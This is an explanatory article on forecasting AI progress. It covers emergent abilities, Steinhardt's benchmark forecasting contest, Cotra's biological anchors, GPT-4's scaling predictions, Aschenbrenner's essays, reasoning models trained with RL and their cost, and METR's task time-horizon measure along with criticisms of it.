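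One example from Wei and colleagues is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its design might be to blame, since it reads text in only one direction. Google's later model PaLM scored above chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute, so more scale overcame what had looked like a limit of the method. The scale needed for an ability can also fall. With 70 billion weights, Chinchilla reached a level on the MMLU benchmark that Gopher had needed 280 billion to reach, and Wei and colleagues expected better data to reduce the scale needed for other abilities.

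In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and then 99%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. Gradual improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found mostly smooth curves when they replotted results with continuous measures, but accepted that some real jumps could exist.

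Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still close to zero. They thought scoring methods could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get wrong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports them with tests of partly trained models on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark, using two continuous measures, one of which was the probability of the correct choice. Both measures, like ordinary accuracy, began to improve only after pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level.

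The dispute matters less for forecasting than it may seem, because the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one. Somebody who relies on a model for arithmetic needs the whole sum to be right. A smooth measure shows early progress, but a forecaster would also have to know what level of it corresponds to useful performance, and Wei and colleagues could not derive that level from the loss.

### A forecasting contest

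In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, set up a contest to test how well people could predict AI benchmark scores. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes of $5,000 per question. They gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems without multiple-choice answers, and the best score on it at the time was 6.9%.

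Steinhardt gives the outcome in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022):

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (naming objects in deliberately altered images) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

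The forecasters had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and in 2021 Steinhardt had been surprised that they chose even that early a date. The results on both MATH and MMLU were far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Chinchilla's MMLU score, published in March 2022, already exceeded the 63.4% they expected for June 2023.

Timing and the contest's interface partly excuse the forecasters' miss on MATH. Google published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due, so the miss would have looked much smaller if the release had come a day later. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and that forecast had no such limit. It gave about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, four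 years later. Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, also entered the contest. He called his own prediction "quite poor" and said the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even with a better interface.

Commenters on Steinhardt's post suggested how the forecasters could have done better. Few people had tried MATH by mid-2021, and those who had did not use chain-of-thought prompting or take the most common answer from many attempts, both of which Minerva's result relied on. One commenter recalled that scores on an earlier language test had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. A low score on a new benchmark is weak evidence of slow progress, partly because few people have worked on it yet. The forecasters did not always underestimate progress, though, since resistance to altered images improved more slowly than they predicted.

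### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra forecast when somebody could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. Her method did not depend on predicting individual skills. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and Kaplan and colleagues thank her for discussing their paper. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast.

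Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six comparisons with biology, called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What the estimate is based on | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The operations a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network about as powerful as a brain, which learns from feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
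| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The operations of all nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. The three neural network anchors use scaling laws. They estimate how large the network must be from a comparison with the brain, then use measured trends in machine learning to estimate how much data a network of that size needs. "Horizon" here means how long a model has to act before training can measure how well it did, which differs from METR's time horizon.

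The anchors are far apart. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, a billion seconds of growing up (about 32 years) comes to 10²⁴ operations before any adjustment, and training GPT-3 had already taken about a third of that. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations.

The second step was to estimate how much compute people could buy. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of about 1% of US GDP. While all three trends last, effective compute doubles roughly every nine months, but in her model they all eventually slow down.

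She could then calculate, for each year, the probability that the affordable compute exceeded the requirement. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Going from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations takes 56 doublings, or more than forty years even at nine months each. No measurement determines the right weights. Cotra did not claim much precision, and later wrote that her probabilities had "bounced around quite a lot" from day to day.

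Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method. He argued that the compute AI needs depends on what people know about building it, so one good idea could reduce the requirement enormously. In his view, the brain and evolution reveal very little about how much compute is needed. Earlier forecasters had also matched computers to brains, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected human-level machines by about 2010.

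Cotra's report partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. Its efficiency trend allows for better methods, and only 15% of the weight rests on the lifetime and evolution anchors, which come almost entirely from biology. Most of the rest depends on how real networks learn. But a steady trend cannot represent a sudden breakthrough, so his objection supports the possibility of a much earlier date more strongly than it supports a later one.

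On 3 August 2022, five weeks after the MATH result, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. When Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, a reader asked him to add the 15% figure to the title so that people wouldn't assume they had nothing to worry about before 2040.

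Cotra moved her forecast ten years earlier partly because progress had been surprisingly fast. She also found it more plausible that training with quick feedback would be enough, so she gave more weight to the anchors that require less compute. And she lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, so part of the ten-year change doesn't reflect a faster pace. Chinchilla was a reason to move the forecast later, as a commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* noted. If a network of a given size needs more data than people had thought, training it also takes more compute, and the neural network anchors give later dates. Even the new date soon looked late to many people, though Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the original report got most of its disputed assumptions right.

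## 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, reports of a wall, and models trained to reason

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after Cotra moved her forecast. Many people were already using ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had opened to the public the previous November, so they could compare GPT-4 with the older model behind it, GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for both:

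| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam for US lawyers (simulated) | 213 out of 400 | 298 out of 400 |
| AP Calculus BC (graded 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM-8K (grade-school mathematics) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| AMC 10 (mathematics contest) | 36 out of 150 | 30 out of 150 |
| Hard problems on Leetcode, a programming site | 0 out of 45 | 3 out of 45 |

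The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had expected the best MMLU score to be 63.4% in June 2023, so GPT-4 beat their forecast by 23 points three months early. Some of its other results are weaker evidence of its ability. OpenAI had included part of GSM-8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI also placed GPT-4 in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Eric Martínez of MIT later pointed out that the comparison group contained many people who had already failed once. He estimated that GPT-4 would fall below the 69th percentile in a more typical group. GPT-4 also remained weak at contest problems, ranking in the bottom 5% of competitive programmers.

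People's expectations changed quickly. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan gave GPT-3.5 a D on his midterm and bet that no AI would get an A on his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later. That same month, thousands of people signed an open letter asking labs not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2022 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047.

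### Predicting GPT-4 from small models

A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat, so OpenAI could not tune it by trial and error. Instead it built its training software to behave consistently at every scale, trained small models with the same methods, and fitted a curve to their losses:

**L(C) = aCᵇ + c**

C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used, like E in DeepMind's formula. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. Each small model used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without looking at its results, and tested the prediction on company code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

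DeepMind's formula may explain why such a simple curve can work. Suppose a lab increases both weights and tokens in proportion to the square root of compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponents, the loss from limited model size and the loss from limited data then both fall roughly as compute to the power −0.18, so a single term can approximate their sum. Ten thousand times more compute would cut the removable part of the loss about fivefold. OpenAI did not publish the constants for its own curve.

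OpenAI also predicted a skill. On HumanEval, it found that

**−E[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ**

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, E is the average over problems, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. They were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. But the method only covers problems that every small model solves at least once in many attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. Abilities that small models lack altogether, which Wei and colleagues had called emergent, were beyond its reach.

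Other skills stayed hard to predict. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI published no forecast of the exam scores that surprised the public. It also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, citing competition and safety.

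### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. The first, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, calls it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's or engineer's work by 2027. He measures progress in factors of ten, adding up the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He then projects similar growth by the end of 2027 and asks what another jump of that size would bring.

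Aschenbrenner started with training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. Over the longer run, compute for the largest models had grown about 3.2-fold a year. He thought another 100-fold increase by the end of 2027 was very likely and a 1,000-fold increase plausible, partly because of rumours about chip orders.

Aschenbrenner next considers algorithmic efficiency. Researchers had measured a gain of about half an order of magnitude a year in image recognition from 2012 to 2021, and Epoch AI had estimated a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. The leading labs no longer published their methods, so Aschenbrenner also looked at prices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, came close to GPT-4's level and cost 57 to 85 times less. He acknowledges that these prices are for running a model and may not track the cost of training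 one.

Together the two trends add one order of magnitude a year. Over the nearly five years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027, that makes a factor of about 100,000, which is Aschenbrenner's best guess. His range is 3 to 6 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.5 to 6 between GPT-2 and GPT-4. At the low end, the next jump would be much smaller than the last.

Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to mean removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has, for example by letting it write out its reasoning or giving it tools. On a set of METR's tasks, GPT-4 scored 5% straight after pretraining, 20% as released and nearly 40% once developers had improved its later training and scaffolding. Aschenbrenner expected the biggest gain to come from longer thinking. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently correspond to a few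 minutes of human thought, and a few million would correspond to months. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their mistakes, three months before OpenAI released a model trained in much that way.

The last step in Aschenbrenner's argument is to convert orders of magnitude of effective compute into ability, which no scaling law does. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argues that a second jump of the same size could lead to models that outperform people with PhDs.

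| Step | Projection from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Basis in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 100-fold very likely, 1,000-fold plausible | Past growth estimated from data, future growth judged | Spending has kept pace, but labs rarely disclose training compute |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10- to 1,000-fold | Measured for images, estimated for language | Still uncertain at the leading labs |
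| Unhobbling | From chatbot to a stand-in for a remote worker | Examples and judgment | Long reasoning and agents have arrived |
| Ability | Another jump like GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Analogy with schoolchildren | Exam scores rose as expected, full automation of research is still a forecast |

The compute step looks sound so far. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and Aschenbrenner's figure of 3.2 falls between the two. Spending is an imperfect check, since it also covers serving customers and a dollar buys more compute each year. Aschenbrenner also expected models to master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% at the time, and Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.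 His revenue forecast was too high. He expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but *How did Leopold do?* (2026), which relied on the AI model Claude for most of its checking, put the best figure in March 2026 at $60 billion.

Aschenbrenner also argues that AGI should come this decade or else perhaps much later. Nobody knows how many orders of magnitude more effective compute it requires, so he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude rather than years. He expects about ten of them this decade. By then, the largest computing clusters would cost up to $1 trillion, and spending could not keep multiplying. A forecaster who accepts this should put a lot of probability on the next few years and spread the rest over a long period afterward. The argument doesn't establish how likely AGI is to arrive within the first ten orders of magnitude.

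In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in Lawfare, Trent Kannegieter (2024) criticized Aschenbrenner's essay, objecting that GPT-4 was not at all like a high-school student. It could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few students could, but it also invented court cases and got sums wrong once the numbers were long enough. Putting people and models on one scale, he argued, hides these differences. He also argued that language models match patterns rather than reason, that nobody knew how to stop them making things up, and that Aschenbrenner relied on faith that somebody would solve the coming shortage of data.

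Kannegieter argued that models couldn't reason, citing a puzzle test called ARC on which the best AI score was 43% and people averaged 84%. That evidence was out of date within five months. He also questioned Aschenbrenner's hope that language models could improve by practising, as AlphaGo had, because most work, unlike Go, has no clear winner. This problem still limits reinforcement learning, since AI research includes a good deal of work that a computer can't check.

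### The reports of a wall

Aschenbrenner had named the shortage of text as one thing that could stop progress. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, while one large archive of the public web held about 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Labs can train on the same text repeatedly, but the benefit falls to almost nothing after about 16 passes.

In November 2024, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were disappointing the labs. The Information wrote that OpenAI employees who had tested its next large model, code-named Orion, saw a much smaller improvement than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and no reliable improvement on some tasks, including coding. Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's largest new Claude model was behind schedule. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May to start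 Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said everyone was now looking for the next thing. At the NeurIPS conference in December, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered on social media that "there is no wall". Neither OpenAI nor its competitors published loss figures for their latest models, so outsiders could not tell whether loss had stopped following the scaling laws or had kept falling as predicted without bringing the skills the labs wanted. Individual training runs could also have gone wrong for ordinary engineering reasons. The press accounts, which relied mostly on unnamed employees, established that people inside several labs were disappointed,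 but not why.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Some disappointment was predictable, because the increase in compute was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had early access, put GPT-4.5's pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, the new increase was only a little more than half as large. GPT-4 also benefited from better data and from training on human feedback, which GPT-3 lacked at release. The scaling laws would roughly predict a model moderately better than GPT-4, so GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that they failed. It does suggest that pretraining alone had become an expensive way to improve a flagship model.

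### o1: training a model to reason

OpenAI already had another way to improve its models. In September 2024 it had released a preview of o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Earlier models could do this when prompted, but o1 learned to do it well through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI described the method only in outline. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published a detailed recipe for a similar model in January 2025. The training program gives the model a problem with a known answer and collects a batch of attempts, say 16. Each attempt scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so if 4 are right, the average is 0.25. The program then raises the probability of every token in the successful attempts in proportion to 0.75, the amount by which they exceed the average. It lowers the probability of every token in the failed attempts in proportion to 0.25,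 the amount by which they fall short. The program doesn't score the reasoning itself. Habits such as checking a result or starting again become more common because attempts that contain them succeed more often.

DeepSeek applied this training directly to a pretrained model. The model's answers grew longer as training went on, and its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes attempts easy to score. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, its main model at the time.

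OpenAI also published charts of o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning (RL) and against inference compute. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line on both, with compute on a logarithmic axis. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, reports that 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, and 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Labs that were short of new text could therefore still improve their models by using more compute, at least on problems with checkable answers. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic describing this as a change in what the labs were scaling, from pretraining in 2020–2023 to a focus on RL in 2024.

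### o3 and the price of an answer

On 20 December 2024, three months after o1, OpenAI announced o3 and reported its result on ARC-AGI-1, the puzzle test that Kannegieter had cited. François Chollet, then at Google, created the test in 2019 to measure whether a system can work out a new rule from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o scored about 5%.

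ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. With 6 attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts and 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. That was higher than the human average Kannegieter had given, but the two scores came from different sets of puzzles. This version of o3 had trained on some of the test's public examples.

ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper setting cost about $20 per task, which implied about $3,400 for the more expensive one. In 2025, after OpenAI priced a comparable model, ARC Prize raised its estimates about tenfold, to $200 and roughly $30,000. It estimated that a person would solve a task for about $5. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used far less compute. In ARC Prize's tests, it scored 53% at medium reasoning effort and about 61% at high effort.

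So o3 showed that AI could do something many people had thought beyond language models, but at a price almost nobody would pay. Its significance for the pace of progress depends on whether prices stay that high.

### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of progress

Ord thinks the new method will run out of affordable compute. His first argument is that most of its benefit comes from longer answers. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, which it probably came from. Reinforcement learning somewhat improved answers of the same length, but the model gained much more from using chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. The extra training added perhaps 1% to the cost of making such a model, while the long answers multiply the cost of each use by 30.

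He then notes that the line for RL compute on OpenAI's chart is about half as steep as the line for inference compute, so the same gain needs twice as many orders of magnitude. He estimates that raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute, compared with 100 times more inference compute. Extrapolating exactly from the rise from 33% to 66% gives a figure nearer 4,000 for RL, but OpenAI's later chart for o3 supports the larger figure. It showed accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

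To compare this with pretraining, Ord uses two earlier studies of the trade-off between training and inference. They suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute helps about as much as 100 times more pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so the same gain would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. RL is this inefficient partly because a model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining it gets feedback on every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

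Labs could accept such a bad rate because they started with very little RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises total compute by only about 9%. If the two use equal amounts, ten times more RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute in its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Another millionfold increase in RL would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips used for Grok 4 with five data centres as large as the one that trained it. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning from RL, after which labs would mostly have to pay for longer answers to make further gains.

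Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL works largely by making long answers useful, but disputes that the added cost lasts. Developers reduce it by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more briefly, and running them on better chips. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

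It also objects to the exchange rate, which Ord read off a few points on charts whose compute figures OpenAI had mostly removed. A better training algorithm could also change the slope. In one study that Epoch AI cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much accuracy per tenfold increase in compute as the older one. That would be enough to close the gap between RL and inference, although the study used far less compute than o1 or o3.

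Epoch AI's case is stronger on price than on the exchange rate, where it mainly gives reasons for doubt. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also find that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very fast, but that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models, which is closer to Ord's point. Epoch AI concedes that cheaper models may look better on benchmarks than they are in use. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* warns that a shortage of compute could raise the price of the most capable models even as weaker ones get cheaper.

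Some of the rise in bills comes from models taking on larger tasks, rather than from inefficiency. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks need more compute for the same reason that they take a person more hours. If an AI does a week's work for less than a week's wages, it is still economical to use, even if the bill is large.

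For predicting when advanced AI could arrive, Ord's exchange rate bears on when a lab first achieves an ability, and falling prices determine how soon the ability then spreads. On Epoch AI's figures, an ability that is unaffordable at first could become common within two or three years. The slowdown Ord expected had not appeared in general measures of capability by September 2026. Those measures were still rising at the faster pace that began around April 2024, but the labs have not disclosed how much RL and inference compute this took.

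## 2025: the length of tasks AI can finish becomes the leading measure

By early 2025 the best models could answer PhD-level science questions but still struggled with errands such as booking a flight. In AXRP's *47*, a podcast interview recorded that September, METR researcher David Rein called them geniuses in some sense but "kind of idiots still". He had worked on GPQA, the science test that Aschenbrenner expected models to master, and thought such tests mostly measure how much expertise a question requires. METR wanted a measure closer to the number of steps a model can take before it goes wrong, on a scale that could cover both GPT-2 and the newest agents.

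*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed ranking tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR combined three sets of tasks:

| Set | Tasks | Time for a skilled person | Example |
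|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a language model after someone has scrambled part of it |

METR wrote the shortest tasks so it could include old models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail every task that takes a person more than a minute, so their horizons depend entirely on single-step tasks such as choosing a file.

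To time the longer tasks, METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work in the same computing environment as the models. Its own staff timed the shortest tasks. In all, people spent over 2,500 hours on about 800 attempts. METR discarded the failed attempts and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than the ordinary mean. If three people take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary mean is 70. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the time instead. On RE-Bench, everybody had eight hours, and the average human score became the pass mark.

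Each model, equipped with scaffolding, then attempted each task about eight times. A program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. To these results METR fitted a logistic curve:

**P(success) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)**

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. x is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each doubling of task length lowers x by β. When t equals h, x is 0 and the chance of success is one half.

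Suppose a model has these invented success rates:

| Human time | Success rate | Log-odds | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 90% | 2.20 | 91% |
| 16 minutes | 75% | 1.10 | 74% |
| 64 minutes | 45% | −0.20 | 46% |
| 256 minutes | 20% | −1.39 | 20% |

From 4 to 256 minutes is six doublings, and the log-odds fall by about 3.6, so β is about 0.6 per doubling. The fitted line crosses zero at 52 minutes, which is the model's 50% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. The line reaches that value 2.3 doublings below 52 minutes, so the 80% horizon is about 11 minutes.

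The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the 50% horizons of 13 models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a straight line. The line gave a doubling time of 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. METR (2026) re-measured the newer models and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019.

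Rein recalls that METR drew its first version of the graph in December 2024 using only that year's models, which gave a doubling time of about four months. The team then checked whether the trend extended backwards. Models since 2023, tested on only the longer tasks, gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the rate for the whole six years. Models from 2024 onward gave only 104 days, but six models were too few to show whether the pace had changed.

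The failed attempts give some idea of what had improved. METR's reviewers found that in 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, though o1 was failing at harder tasks.

### The projection to month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues set their threshold at one month of work, or 167 hours. A new employee often starts to be useful after about a month, so a model with that horizon might be able to pick up the background to a job as a person does. Their simplest calculation starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, which must double eight times to reach 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, that takes 4.8 years from o1's release, which gives the autumn of 2029. Their full analysis has a central estimate of late 2029 and an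 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 holds, there is a 50% chance that models reach the threshold in 2027 or early 2028.

That interval is narrow because it covers only noise in the measurements. The researchers say their main uncertainties are whether the results carry over to real work and whether the growth rate will change. The rate might rise if AI takes over part of AI research, which they thought likely to matter once horizons reached tens of hours. It might fall if compute becomes scarce or if training models to act as agents was a one-time gain. The projection also covers only month-long software tasks, so its date is not a forecast of AGI.

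### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar code

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. A program can score them, nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely short, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a need for coordination in real time. The average task had 3.2 and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional kind of messiness lowered success by about 8%, compared with what the task's length alone would predict.

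In reply to the criticism, METR says that the trend was similar on messy tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points after January 2023 in both the tidier and the messier half. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks METR should have led with this figure. That ceiling can't hold for the shorter messy tasks, given the 40-point rise, but it is a fair warning about the longer ones. The comparison also includes no tasks with a messiness score above 8. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of the tasks messy, because the model is always told what to do, and much of the difficulty in real work is deciding what to do. METR has shown that moderate messiness lowers performance without changing the trend, but its data don't cover very messy work.

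Another objection to the human times is that the people METR timed had never seen the code before. METR checked this on software issues from one of its own projects. A bug that a METR engineer fixed in 5 minutes took a contractor 81 minutes. On the four tasks both groups attempted, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the engineers' times would suggest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* accepts the point and explains that an eight-hour horizon is closer to eight hours of work by a new hire or a remote contractor than by an experienced employee.

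Witkin thinks the human completion times themselves are unreliable. METR had about three successful timings per task, from people it had found mainly through its own network. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, and gave a bonus for speed only to the fastest person on each task. The confidence intervals in the paper leave out the uncertainty in these times. METR's defenders answer that if every time is too long by the same factor, the trend line moves down but keeps its slope. Witkin replies that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves the most time, and that this would make the true doubling time longer.

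As a rough estimate, the horizon doubled about ten times in six years at the measured rate. If the longest task times were ten times too high and the shortest were correct, the error would account for 3.3 of those doublings, and the remaining seven would have taken about ten months each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would then be 6 minutes instead of 59, and a one-month horizon would arrive around 2034 instead of 2029. Witkin's objection, with an error near the middle of the range METR found, would therefore delay the date by about five years, which doesn't support his conclusion that the graph carries almost no information.

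Other errors would instead make METR's horizons too low. Keeping only people's successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, especially the longest ones, which more than half of the people often failed.

Two more weaknesses mainly affect the results for individual models. Witkin checked 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks and found that 11 had published solutions and another 10 had public tasks, so models may have been trained on some of the answers. Much of the progress in 2025 was on tasks lasting one to four hours, and METR had only 14 of these, according to *How to game the METR plot*. A lab could change its ranking by improving on a few of them. Kwa and colleagues had trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks raises or lowers every model's horizon together.

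### Reliability

An employer wouldn't keep a person who failed half the time, but requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the projected date by only about 16 months on the long-run trend. The 80% horizon is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of 2.3 doublings, and both grow at the same rate.

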